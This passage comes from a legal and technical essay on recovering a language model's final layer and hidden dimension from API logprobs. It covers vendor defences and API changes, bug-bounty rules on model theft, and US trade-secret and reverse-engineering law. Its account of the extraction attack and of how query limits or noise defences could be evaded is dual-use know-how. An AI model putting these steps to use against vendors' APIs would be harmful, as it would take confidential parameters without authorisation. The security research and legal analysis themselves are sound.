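A vendor could also add small random errors to the logits, but this defense is harder to get right. The errors would have to be the same every time a customer sent the same prompt, or the customer could average them away. Carlini and colleagues simulated such noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage to measure how much it degrades the recovered layer. More noise makes extraction harder but also makes the logprobs less useful to honest customers. Noise also protects the weights better than the hidden dimension, which remained visible in Khilar's toy model even when the noise was as large as the logits.

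A vendor could limit the number of biased queries a customer may send for each prompt, because the attacker needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model has hidden dimensions. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 200 biased queries per prompt gives the attacker 1,000 logits, too few to measure a model with more dimensions than that. But a limit set to suit a particular model would reveal roughly how many hidden dimensions that model has. The vendor would also have to record every customer's queries and, because one attacker can open many accounts, pool those records across all customers, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk. They are also not hopeful about software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries, because attackers have often evaded it.

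One proposed defense is to make the model look wider than it is. After training, the vendor adds extra columns to the output projection matrix, at right angles to the real ones, and extends each hidden vector with random numbers to match. The extra columns are large enough to produce realistic singular values but leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

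This trick would also need random numbers that stay the same whenever a prompt is repeated. An attacker assembles each list of logits from thousands of queries, and if the numbers changed between queries, the false dimensions would look like ordinary noise. Even when it works, the trick mainly hides the width, because the matrix that the attacker recovers still contains the real columns, mixed with false ones.

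A vendor could remove the weakness by changing the architecture. One way is to split the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step in between, and make the middle wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the second half alone would hold more than 10 billion weights, more than the entire smallest LLaMA model. Finlayson and colleagues prefer designs without the weakness, such as models that write text one byte at a time. A byte has only 256 possible values, far fewer than the hidden dimension of a large model, so the logits can vary independently. The vendor would have to train a new model, but would also avoid some other problems that large vocabularies cause.

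### Logprobs since 2024

Both companies have kept changing which models return logprobs, mostly without giving a reason. Carlini and colleagues attribute the March 2024 changes to their attack, but the later restrictions could have other causes.

At OpenAI, whether a model returns logprobs has depended on whether it is a reasoning model, one that writes intermediate text before it answers. Users on the company's forum report that no reasoning model has returned logprobs since the first, o1-preview. One customer had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, but had to stop after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another user, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that developers can expect from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

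GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, has reasoning switched off by default, and users found it returned logprobs in that mode. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did too, but not reliably. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, while the two later models returned a server error when asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These errors look like faults, since OpenAI has separate error messages for requests it means to refuse.

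This rule is probably not meant to protect the last layer. The same model runs with reasoning on or off, so refusing logprobs in only one mode would do little to hide the layer.

The newest models are more restricted. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't provide logprobs or let customers change its temperature or top_p, two settings that control how often a model picks less likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such settings might leak logits, because a customer who can make unlikely tokens common enough can count them. Fixing the settings would therefore make extraction harder, but OpenAI lists the restrictions as points to consider when switching models and doesn't mention extraction.

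Google at first moved in the opposite direction. On 16 July 2025, about 16 months after the paper came out, Dong announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Dong recommended them for sorting reviews, suggesting the next word as a user types, and checking whether an answer is based on the documents supplied.

In 2026, logprobs disappeared from the Gemini 3 models. A developer wrote in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that two preview models had returned them until the day of the post. A second user said that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them, and guessed that Google was preparing to move the Gemini 3 models out of preview. The problem with 2.5 may have been temporary or limited to some customers, since the user J_Kvt was getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash after the release of Gemini 3.6 Flash. One reply called the change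 intentional but gave no reason for it.

These restrictions make recovery harder, whatever the vendors' motives. Trade-secret law determines whether they also count as reasonable steps to keep the parameters secret.

### What vendors count as model theft

Google and Microsoft have also had to define model theft for their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security problems. In October 2023, Google published criteria for reports about its AI products. It would accept attacks that extract "the exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model, but not less precise extraction or any extraction from a model that isn't confidential.

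Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* applied the same test, with rewards from $100 to $13,337. Google distinguishes a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature. It says it should often keep such a feature and add protection against large-scale misuse. Logprobs fit that description well, and OpenAI took much the same approach in March 2024 when it kept both options but separated them.

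Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google was moving AI vulnerability reports into a separate programme in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists model theft among the problems that qualify. The test may have become stricter, since VPNHub's *google launches ai vulnerability reward program* says it covers attacks that extract "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters". On an ordinary reading, that excludes attacks that recover only one layer of a language model. Google also pays less for model theft than for other serious problems. According to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, it pays up to $5,000 for model theft, compared with a basic maximum of $20,000 for attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions.

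Microsoft (2023) announced a classification of AI vulnerabilities in August. It defines model stealing as the ability to infer or extract a trained model's architecture or weights. Microsoft rates this as critical if the architecture or weights are confidential, a higher rating than it gives to reconstructing confidential training data. The category covers only information that someone infers by using the model, for example through its normal interface. If someone gets the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats it as an ordinary leak.

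Microsoft requires only that the extraction be accurate enough, not exact, and gives the example of a "functionally equivalent copy" made from the model's responses. Read strictly, that means a copy that gives the same answer as the original to every input, which includes a network with equivalent parameters but not a distilled model. The theft of a confidential model would qualify for Microsoft's Copilot bounty, which accepts only problems that Microsoft rates critical or important.

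Neither company has said how its rules apply to the results of 2024. On the wording, the likely answers are:

| Result | Google, 2023 | Google, 2025, as reported | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hidden dimension | Unclear: exact, but only one part of the architecture | Probably not | Probably |
| Last layer up to an unknown *G* | Unclear: equivalent to the stored weights, but not identical | Probably not | Probably, if accurate enough |
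| Distilled model with similar behaviour | No | No | No, unless functionally equivalent |

A "no" in the table means only that the company wouldn't pay for the report. Whether customers may distil the model depends largely on the vendor's contract terms. Google also tells researchers to test only their own accounts and to break no laws, even when an attack qualifies for a reward.

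## Whether the recovered numbers are a trade secret

A vendor that sues over recovered parameters has to prove they were a trade secret before it matters how the defendant got them. The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and almost every state has adopted some version of a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes the federal Act's substantive rules as nearly identical to the model law's, so state decisions are a fair guide to both.

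### The test and the easy case

The federal definition is in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), part of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021). It covers "all forms and types" of technical, scientific and business information, including formulas and codes. Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, divides the rest of the definition into four requirements:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
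- The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.
- People who could profit from it do not generally know it.
- Those people could not readily ascertain it through proper means.

A list of numbers can meet this test. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) notes that trade-secret law can protect purely mathematical concepts, which patent and copyright law have historically not covered, and names model weights as an example. Weights can qualify even though a training program set them. Hrdy's *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025) points out that trade-secret law, unlike patent and copyright law, does not require a human creator.

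A full set of weights for a closed commercial model is the easiest to classify as a trade secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* says such weights "comfortably satisfy" the definition. Hrdy is more cautious, and answers "potentially" when asked whether they qualify in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). But courts have long let software companies claim source code as a secret after selling millions of compiled copies, because compiled code is hard to turn back into source. A model behind an API is less exposed, since customers never receive the weights and nobody has shown how to compute all of a production language model's weights from its answers.

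The doubts concern the last layer, which an attacker can recover only as *W* · *G*, and the hidden dimension.

### What a rival could do with the numbers

A rival with all the weights could sell the same service without paying for the training. The last layer can't run on its own, and both 2024 research teams saw little immediate harm in exposing it. Still, Carlini and colleagues gave some reasons for wanting it. The layer reveals the model's width, makes the rest of the model slightly less opaque to future attackers, and may show how a vendor's models compare in size.

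The statute counts potential value, so a vendor could point to those future attacks, though a court may require more than the possibility that someone will invent one. A better argument is that knowing the layer makes distillation cheaper. Someone who knows the last layer up to *G* can collect further full outputs with a small fraction of the usual queries, and those outputs are good material for training a copy. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason to keep even the transformed layer from its rivals.

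The hidden dimension is worth less. A rival could use it to roughly estimate the model's running costs when setting its own prices, but it wouldn't help the rival build a better model.

The closest decided case is *MEI-GSR Holdings v. Peppermill Casinos*, which the Nevada Supreme Court decided in 2018. A Peppermill employee had used a slot-machine key to open a competitor's machines and read their par values, the percentage of the money played that each machine should keep for the house. JD Supra's *Slot Machine Holds Are Not Trade Secrets* describes the par value of a single machine at a given moment as "essentially worthless", whereas the values for a whole casino floor can be very useful to a competitor. One model's hidden dimension is rather like one machine's par value, and a rival would learn more from the hidden dimensions of every model a vendor sells, along with their prices.

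Courts have sometimes found trade-secret value in minor information. In *AvidAir Helicopter Supply v. Rolls-Royce* (2011), AvidAir had obtained an updated engine-overhaul document and argued that its differences from public versions were trivial. The Eighth Circuit still protected the document, noting that AvidAir had avoided the "burdensome expense" of reverse engineering the changes. Graves criticises the decision for relying on commercial morality. Even if the decision is right, its reasoning would not help OpenAI much with ada, because recovering that model's last layer through the API cost only about $4 in January 2024, so anyone who stole it then would have avoided little expense.

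### Whether a number that anyone can compute is secret

That price is the basis of the main argument against protection, which goes as follows:

1. Anyone can open an account and send queries to the API.
2. Calculating a number from the answers is a proper means of learning it, because the statute excludes reverse engineering from improper means.
3. The calculation is quick and cheap for the people who could profit from the number.
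4. Information that such people can work out quickly and cheaply by proper means is readily ascertainable.
5. The number is therefore not a trade secret, and even someone who breaks in and copies it has not stolen one.

The slot-machine case supports the last two steps. In *Stolen Info Is Not Trade Secret If It Can Be Reverse Engineered*, Fowkes and Christensen (2018) report that, according to several experts who testified, members of the public could work out a par value without opening the machine. The jury accepted that they could do so by tracking the money going in and out, and found that the par values were not trade secrets. Peppermill had admitted obtaining them improperly and had agreed to a $1 million regulatory fine, but it won the case, and the Nevada Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Recovering a model's hidden dimension involves the same kind of inference, working out an internal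 setting from inputs and outputs.

Other courts have looked at how long the work would take and what it would cost. Graves collects these examples:

| Case | Information | Work needed | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weins v. Sporleder* (1997) | Formula of a feed supplement | 20 minutes with a microscope, or up to five days and about $27 for chemical analysis | No |
| *Flotec v. Southern Research* (1998) | Dimensions of a product | A few hours for skilled engineers | No |
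| *Stenstrom Petroleum v. Mesch* (2007) | Spreadsheet for calculating bids | Two to three days | No |
| *Kubik v. Hull* (1974) | Product design | At least 30 hours, perhaps four months | Yes |
| *United States v. Sing* (2016) | Circuit schematics | Testing thousands of connections with a meter | Yes |

By these standards, ada's last layer looks like the feed supplement. Recovering it took millions of queries. Sending them by hand would be far more tedious than testing a circuit by hand, but a program sends them. The two gpt-3.5-turbo models are harder to classify. Recovering their last layers would have cost thousands of dollars, though that is a small sum for a company that trains language models.

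Graves would resist the fourth step, despite wanting courts to take ready ascertainability more seriously. Graves thinks the phrase should mean information that people can easily gather from several public sources, such as journals and catalogues. Working backwards from a product is reverse engineering, which most statutes treat separately. A federal court in Georgia made the same distinction in *Arconic v. Universal Alloy* (2019), calling ready ascertainability a threshold question about whether a secret exists and reverse engineering a defence to misappropriation. If other courts follow, the $4 calculation might be a defence only for people who actually do it. A hacker who copied the layer from OpenAI's servers could not necessarily argue that buying queries would have been just as easy.

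Many courts don't draw this line, however, and the official commentary on the uniform act doesn't draw it clearly. The commentary first mentions trade journals and reference books, then adds that competitors can readily copy some products as soon as they are on the market. By contrast, it says that if reverse engineering a product is "lengthy and expensive", whoever does it can hold the result as their own trade secret. A company that spent heavily on extracting a model's parameters by lawful means, and told no one, might therefore have its own trade secret in them.

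The second step matters most in a case against someone who queried the API. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that information that is easy to extract can still qualify for protection if the only techniques for extracting it are improper. Unlike a casino visitor watching a slot machine, every API customer has to accept the vendor's terms, so a court that found the calculation improper for one customer would probably find it improper for all of them. Nobody could then ascertain the number by proper means, however little the calculation cost. If the calculation is proper, the customer has not misappropriated anything, whether or not the number is a secret. The low cost of recovery therefore matters most to defendants who got the number some other way, such as an employee who leaked it.

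### Skill, novelty and the date of the taking

A vendor could reply that recovering the numbers is difficult even if it costs little. Few people know what singular value decomposition is, and fewer would have thought of applying it to a chatbot's logprobs. But the 2016 Act changed the federal definition, which used to refer to what "the public" could ascertain, and now refers to people who can obtain economic value from the information. For a model's weights, those people are mainly other AI companies, whose engineers learned this mathematics as students. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses a similar standard, under which information is not secret if it is readily accessible to the circles that normally deal with information of that kind.

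A better reply is that the method was new. The $4 price assumes that someone has already invented it, and even its inventors took years to see that it would work on commercial APIs. The statute doesn't set a date for judging whether information is readily ascertainable. A 1979 draft of the uniform act referred to "the time of alleged misappropriation", but in a section on evidence that the drafters later dropped. Using that date still makes sense, because a thief who takes a real secret should still be liable even if someone later finds an easy way to work it out.

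In *Water Services v. Tesco Chemicals* (1969), the Fifth Circuit protected the design of a water-purification system partly because competitors had failed to duplicate it in its four years on the market. On that reasoning, ada's hidden dimension was probably still a secret in 2022. By the winter of 2023–24 the case for secrecy was weaker, because Finlayson's team and others were independently working out all or part of the method. After the paper was published on 11 March 2024, anyone with access to a vulnerable API could follow its instructions.

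This kind of change is common in trade-secret law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* cites a 1970 decision in which the Fifth Circuit held that hiring an aerial photographer to record the layout of an unfinished plant might be improper. Online maps have since made that sort of information readily ascertainable.

A model's hidden dimension can also become harder to ascertain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so the 2024 method as published doesn't work on it. Ellis and colleagues' method for more restricted APIs still needs some logprobs, and it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for a rough estimate of the hidden dimension. If there is no cheaper way to find the exact number, it is hardly "readily" ascertainable.

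If the vendor sues under state law, the answer may also depend on the state. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, left ready ascertainability out of its definition of a trade secret, so defendants can raise it only as a defense that they must prove. In *Masimo v. True Wearables* (2021), a federal court applying California law went further and refused to consider two conference papers because the defendants had not learned the information from them. The court feared that competitors would otherwise take secrets first and look for public sources afterwards. Graves argues that the decision is almost certainly wrong, because the court confused whether a secret exists with how the defendant got it. Under *Masimo*, an employee who leaked a model's width could not rely on a published extraction method that the employee had never used. Nebraska's statute, by contrast, omits the word "readily",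 so information that others can ascertain by proper means is not a trade secret there, even if ascertaining it is difficult.

### Leaving a known leak open

Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, and before December 2023 OpenAI could hardly have been expected to block an attack that nobody had demonstrated. It had left the architecture out of its technical report, kept the weights on its own servers and required customers to log in. According to Hrdy, courts defer heavily to such technical precautions and to terms of use that restrict what customers may do.

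That deference may have limits. In Written Description, Hrdy says that when someone can extract information from an AI system by simple prompting, without much time, cost or effort, the owner has arguably not taken reasonable precautions. Some courts have held that a software company loses protection for features that any user can plainly see, unless the user has agreed to keep them confidential. A model's hidden dimension is not plainly visible, since finding it takes thousands of prompts and some linear algebra. But once the method is public, the vendor knows that any customer can use it.

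OpenAI changed its API about three months after the researchers reported the flaw and eight days before they published it, so it can make a good case that it took reasonable care. A vendor that read the paper and changed nothing would have a weaker case. It could argue that logit bias and logprobs were useful to honest customers and that the uniform act requires only efforts that are reasonable "under the circumstances". But if it followed Finlayson and colleagues' advice and kept the leak so that customers could audit its models, it would struggle to argue that it was trying to keep the hidden dimension secret. Keeping the leak should not weaken its claim to the layers before the last one, which the leak doesn't expose.

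Closing the leak can't make a published number secret again. It does help protect later models, because newly trained weights are new information and the relevant precautions are those their owner takes at that time. This doesn't apply to numbers carried over from an earlier model. For example, if a vendor retrains all of a model except its last layer, a matrix recovered from that layer in the old version still describes the new one.

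A vendor's terms of use may not oblige users to keep what they extract confidential. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly extracting its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers. OpenEvidence suggested that its terms obliged Pathway to keep the information confidential. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that courts will accept this, because the terms are a standard form that members of the public can't negotiate, but still expects such terms to help a vendor show that it took reasonable measures. The lawsuit raised questions that also apply to recovered parameters, including how many prompts the extraction took and whether that made the secret readily ascertainable. The claim against Pathway ended in October 2025 with these questions unresolved, after another defendant,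 Doximity, had bought Pathway. The claim against Doximity continued.

### A fraction of the model, in altered form

The last layer is only a small part of a large model, and the attacker recovers it in a form altered by *G*. To claim the recovered numbers as a trade secret, a vendor would need to show that neither fact matters.

Courts have been willing to protect parts of a trade secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a public website that drew on the plaintiff's secret database. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that anyone could look up individual quotes, but that taking enough of them must at some point amount to taking the database. This reasoning helps a vendor more when someone has recovered a matrix of 51 million numbers than when they have recovered a single number, such as the hidden dimension.

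The vendor could avoid the question by claiming the last layer itself as the secret, but it would then have to show that the layer is valuable in its own right. It might also face Graves's objection to "gerrymandered" claims, in which a plaintiff lists whatever its product has in common with the defendant's and calls the list a trade secret. The objection is weaker here than in Graves's examples, because the last layer is a real component with its own function.

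Altering a secret doesn't usually make it free to use either. In *Mangren Research v. National Chemical* (1996), former Mangren employees had helped a competitor make a similar mould-release product with a different version of one ingredient. The Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict against the competitor because its product was substantially derived from Mangren's secret formula. *W* · *G* is closer to *W* than the competitor's product was to Mangren's formula, because it contains no independent design work and is mathematically equivalent to the original.

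But this argument makes it harder for the vendor to prove that the attacker took the secret. If the secret is *W* and small differences matter, it is still secret after the attack, but the attacker hasn't taken it. If the secret includes every equivalent of *W*, the attacker has taken it, but any other customer could have done the same for the same few dollars. The vendor would like a broad definition to prove that the defendant took the secret and a narrow one to prove that others couldn't ascertain it.

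Courts have not been consistent enough to rule this out. In *Synygy v. ZS Associates* (2015), a federal court in Pennsylvania let a claim over a report format proceed, partly because of details such as the use of blue and a customer's logo, even though the plaintiff had publicly disclosed similar reports. But in *Fleming Sales v. Bailey* (1985), a federal court in Illinois said it would be unreasonable to require public sources to duplicate a customer list exactly before calling it readily ascertainable. The *Fleming* approach is more sensible for weights, since nobody who wants to use the layer cares which equivalent version they have. A vendor can still avoid this difficulty if the defendant extracted the layer before others could have.

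The hidden dimension raises no such problem, because *G* does not affect it and the attacker learns the exact number.

### What publication did to the secret

Publishing a recovered number can permanently end its secrecy, while recovering it in private leaves it unknown to everyone else. The leading example is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), which also concerned secret numbers and the method for using them. DVDs were encrypted with a system called CSS, and in October 1999 a program that could defeat it, DeCSS, appeared on the internet. Andrew Bunner was one of many people who reposted it. The association that licensed CSS obtained a preliminary injunction against him, but the California Court of Appeal reversed it because the evidence suggested that the information was already widely known. The court added that posting a secret online does not always destroy it, because a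 sufficiently obscure or short-lived posting may never reach the relevant people.

By this standard, the hidden dimensions of ada, babbage and babbage-002 stopped being secrets on 11 March 2024, when Carlini and colleagues published them with OpenAI's agreement. The researchers deleted the matrices they recovered and never released the numbers, so the publication did not make those numbers known, though describing the method may have made them ascertainable.

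OpenAI's request that the researchers withhold gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension was itself a reasonable measure to keep it secret, and the statute covers people who disclose a secret they learned under a duty to keep it. But three days after the researchers' paper came out, Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate of 4,096 for a later version of the model.

Whether this ended the secret depends partly on whether the estimate is right, which is uncertain because the measurement itself pointed to a higher number. If the true figure is 4,096, the number is public and only OpenAI's confirmation is missing, which would be worth little to a rival. If not, the exact dimension remained unknown, but the measurement had narrowed the range so much that hiding it had little value. OpenAI had already blocked the cheap method on 3 March, so readers of the paper could no longer repeat the measurement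 that way. *Bunner* would protect someone who repeats a number that is already widely known, but not the person who first takes a secret improperly and publishes it.

### Hrdy's prediction and the case against it

Hrdy expects courts to protect AI companies much as they protected software companies, by treating technology as secret when customers can use it but can't easily see inside it. Hrdy does not entirely endorse this outcome. Rutgers, where Hrdy teaches, summarised a 2024 talk in which Hrdy called it "a classic overprotection story", because companies can combine secrecy with contracts and keep their legal protection long after the information has become public.

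Devin Owens, a former student of Hrdy's with a background in computer science, argued in a student note that models are so vulnerable to extraction that nobody can really own them. When Hrdy asked a panel of trade-secret specialists in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, several laughed, but Owens insisted that it was possible. Hrdy now accepts that at least partial reverse engineering is possible. But the extraction Owens had in mind trains a new model on the old one's answers, which doesn't reveal the original weights. The evidence from 2024 supports his argument for the hidden dimension and perhaps the last layer of a model with a vulnerable API, but not for the rest of the weights.

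Another argument is that courts should welcome the loss of protection. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) discusses the worry that AI tools will make many companies' secrets easy to work out from public sources. It replies that information so easy to ascertain arguably never deserved protection, and that better tools would raise the standard for what counts as a secret. The same reasoning fits a hidden dimension that costs a dollar to measure. It is less persuasive for the last layer of a large model, because the vendor paid to train those weights and a rival who recovers them did none of that work.

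## Whether calculating parameters from outputs is lawful reverse engineering

Even if a model's last layer is a trade secret, learning it is not always unlawful. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839(5), a person who acquires a trade secret misappropriates it only if they know, or have reason to know, that someone used "improper means" to get it. Section 1839(6) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaching or inducing a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic or other espionage as improper means. It excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Congress added both definitions in 2016.

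How someone acquires a model's parameters also affects what people may do with them. If a customer calculates the last layer by proper means and has no duty to keep it secret or limit its use, the statute doesn't prohibit them from publishing or selling it. If the means were improper, anyone who later uses the parameters knowing that is liable too. A court can order them to pay for the owner's losses and give up their own gains, and can make a further award of up to twice that amount if they acted willfully and maliciously.

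### Why the law permits reverse engineering

The statute doesn't define reverse engineering. The usual definition comes from *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), in which the Supreme Court described it as "starting with the known product and working backward" to find out how someone developed or made it.

*Kewanee* concerned crystals used in radiation detectors. Harshaw Chemical had spent over $1 million learning to grow 17-inch crystals. Former employees, who had promised to keep its methods secret, started Bicron in August 1969 and grew a 17-inch crystal by the following April. An appeals court held that Ohio's trade-secret law conflicted with federal patent law, which gives inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing their inventions. If trade-secret law protected inventors equally well, they would have less reason to publish.

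The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's trade secret law, partly because trade secret protection is weaker than a patent. The owner of a trade secret can't stop others from discovering it by fair means, such as independent invention or reverse engineering. Nobody in the case had reverse engineered anything, but the freedom to do so was part of the Court's reason for letting states protect trade secrets.

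In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned boatbuilders from using a rival's finished hull to make a mould for copies. The Court held unanimously that a state could not forbid the public to reverse engineer an unpatented product on general sale in this way. Moulding a hull reproduces its exact shape without any design work, so the decision protects exact copying as well as imitation. That helps someone who recovers the actual parameters of a vendor's model. But anyone can see a hull's shape, whereas an API vendor never sells the model itself. The ruling also limits only the states, so Congress could still ban parameter recovery.

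### Decoding a lock

The closest precedent for working out the secret itself is the Ninth Circuit's *Chicago Lock Co. v. Fanberg* (1982). The Chicago Lock Company made high-security tubular locks for vending machines and burglar alarms. It kept a secret list matching each lock's serial number to its key code, which describes how the lock's tumblers are arranged. It stamped its keys "Do Not Duplicate", refused to sell blank keys to locksmiths, and supplied replacements only to registered owners.

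An owner who lost a key could instead call a locksmith, who would pick the lock, work out the code and grind a new key. Locksmiths kept notes of the codes to avoid picking the same lock twice. In 1975, Victor Fanberg advertised in a trade journal for these notes. He and his father, both locksmiths, published the codes in two volumes for $49.95, along with others they said they had generated by computer. Anyone with the books, a lock's serial number and the right grinding machine could make a key.

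The trial judge banned the books, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The appeals court assumed that the codes were a trade secret. The company conceded that the Fanbergs could have bought locks, decoded them and published the results, so the dispute was about getting the codes from other locksmiths. That would have been improper if the locksmiths had owed the company a duty of secrecy, but the court found no such duty. The locksmiths did owe one to their own customers, but only the customers could complain if it was breached. The customers owed the company no duty of secrecy, because the owner of a lock is free to decode it. An implied duty not to decode it would have given the company something close to a patent, which state law cannot provide.

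A lock's key code, like a model's weights, is a set of numbers that determines how the product works. The locksmiths recovered the company's actual codes by manipulating the mechanism in a way the company had tried to prevent. The court also treated the Fanbergs' computer calculations as proper reverse engineering.

Under the reasoning in *Fanberg*, if one customer published the outputs needed for an attack, other people could use them freely unless that customer had obtained them improperly, for example by breaching a duty of secrecy to the vendor.

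A vendor could answer that the lock owners had bought their locks and had signed nothing that forbade decoding them. The lock company had also conceded the point that an AI vendor would contest most strongly.

### Collecting millions of insurance quotes

A vendor would prefer to rely on *Compulife v. Newman*, in which Compulife's competitors hired a hacker to run a bot that collected life-insurance quotes from Compulife's public website. Compulife also licensed software that contained an encrypted copy of its database. According to *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, an article published by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, collecting the quotes took the bot four days and would have taken a person thousands of hours.

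The trial judge rejected the claim because each quote was available to the public. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that public availability did not by itself defeat the claim. It reasoned that Compulife had implicitly let people take as many quotes as they could by hand, but that a bot could take far more, so using one to collect an "otherwise infeasible amount of data" might well be improper.

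The Eleventh Circuit compared the bot to the aircraft in *E. I. duPont v. Christopher*, the 1970 case about aerial photographs of an unfinished plant. The photographers had broken no law, but the Fifth Circuit held that their method was improper. The Eleventh Circuit took a very broad rule from that case, that anyone who acquires a secret without permission while its owner is taking reasonable precautions misappropriates it.

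*Christopher* does not support reading this rule literally. The words come from the end of a sentence in which the Fifth Circuit first says that a company may use a competitor's process if it discovers the process by reverse engineering the finished product. A literal reading would prohibit most reverse engineering, because people usually do it without the owner's permission.

In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2024), which followed a second trial, the court upheld an award of $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. It wrote that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate", but it put more weight on what it called the defendants' deceptive behaviour. They had copied the order of Compulife's copyrighted code to make the bot work, and one of them had lied to Compulife to get access to its software.

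Neither decision settles how the reverse-engineering rule applies. The Eleventh Circuit noted in 2020 that the defendants had not claimed to have reverse engineered anything. It also noted that the federal Act expressly exempts reverse engineering while Florida's does not, and called this an important difference. But it analysed only Florida law, because the parties seemed to agree that the two standards were the same.

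*A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) describes the first decision as the only one by a federal appeals court in over five years to expand liability for scraping. Applying that decision to a defendant who can rely on the federal exemption would be a larger expansion.

### Which case parameter recovery resembles

OpenAI had agreed to the extraction of ada's last layer. Suppose instead that a customer did the same thing without permission:

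| | *Fanberg* | *Compulife* | Recovering ada's last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information obtained | Key codes | Insurance quotes | A matrix equivalent to the stored one |
| Method | Picking locks, calculation | Up to 43.5 million automated requests | Fewer than 20 million automated queries, then calculation |
| Access | Customers owned the locks | Free public website | Paid account |
| Deception | None | Copied code and a false statement | None needed |
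| Result | Lawful | Misappropriation | No ruling |

The attack resembles *Compulife* in the number of queries but differs in who was allowed to send them. The Eleventh Circuit was concerned that a bot went beyond what Compulife had implicitly allowed, which was use by people. An API exists so that programs can send queries, and its vendor charges for each one, so a customer who sends 20 million queries is using the service in the same way as other customers, only more than most.

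A rule based on what a person could do by hand would also give odd results. Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regressions with an average of 41 queries, which someone could type in an afternoon. Under such a rule, a person could lawfully recover all the parameters of a small model, while a customer who recovered one layer of a large model might be liable.

The attacker also sends queries that no ordinary customer would send, such as ones that put a large bias on thousands of tokens in turn. But a locksmith who picks a lock isn't using it normally either, and reverse engineers generally want to find out what the maker has kept hidden. If that made their methods improper, the exemption for reverse engineering would cover almost nothing. The queries contain no false statement, since the customer asks for a bias that the documentation allows, and the API returns the correct logprobs.

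A better argument for the vendor is that the recovered matrix is a collection of the model's answers. In the earlier four-token example, the attacker obtained *W* · *G* by writing the logits for two prompts side by side. Each column was an answer from the model, much as each quote in *Compulife* came from the database. The comparison is weaker for a commercial API, which doesn't return complete lists of logits, so the customer has to calculate them from biased logprobs. Even if a court accepted this argument, the vendor would have shown only that the customer acquired the secret, and would still have to prove that the means were improper.

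The comparison with aerial photography doesn't help the vendor much. In *Christopher*, the Fifth Circuit thought it unreasonable to make DuPont pay for a roof over an unfinished plant, but OpenAI closed its leak about three months after learning of it by changing how two options worked together. An AI vendor also sells the answers from which the customer calculates the weights, while DuPont was not selling views of its plant.

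*Fanberg* matches the facts in the table better. That could change if the customer gave a false name to get an account, or opened dozens of accounts under different identities to avoid a query limit. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and a court could find misrepresentation without deciding whether the calculation itself was lawful.

### A product the customer never holds

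A vendor might object that reverse engineering requires having the product, and that an API customer, unlike the locksmiths who had the locks, only sends messages to someone else's computer. Hrdy asks whether courts will compare this to taking apart a purchased product or to hacking into a computer.

The federal statute does not require a reverse engineer to possess the product. The commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act says that a reverse engineer must acquire the known product fairly and honestly, such as by buying it on the open market. That condition is mainly meant to exclude people who steal a product to study it. A customer who pays for API access and analyses the answers has obtained those answers honestly.

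The Nevada slot-machine case also suggests that people don't have to own a product to reverse engineer it lawfully. The jury accepted that casino players, who don't own the machines and can't open them, could work out a par value by proper means.

Possession still matters in practice because a lock's manufacturer can't stop a buyer from testing the lock at home for years, whereas an API vendor can end a customer's access. Any query sent after that may raise questions under computer-access law as well as trade-secret law. The objection therefore has more force against someone who returns under a new name after the vendor has closed their account.

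### When the terms forbid it

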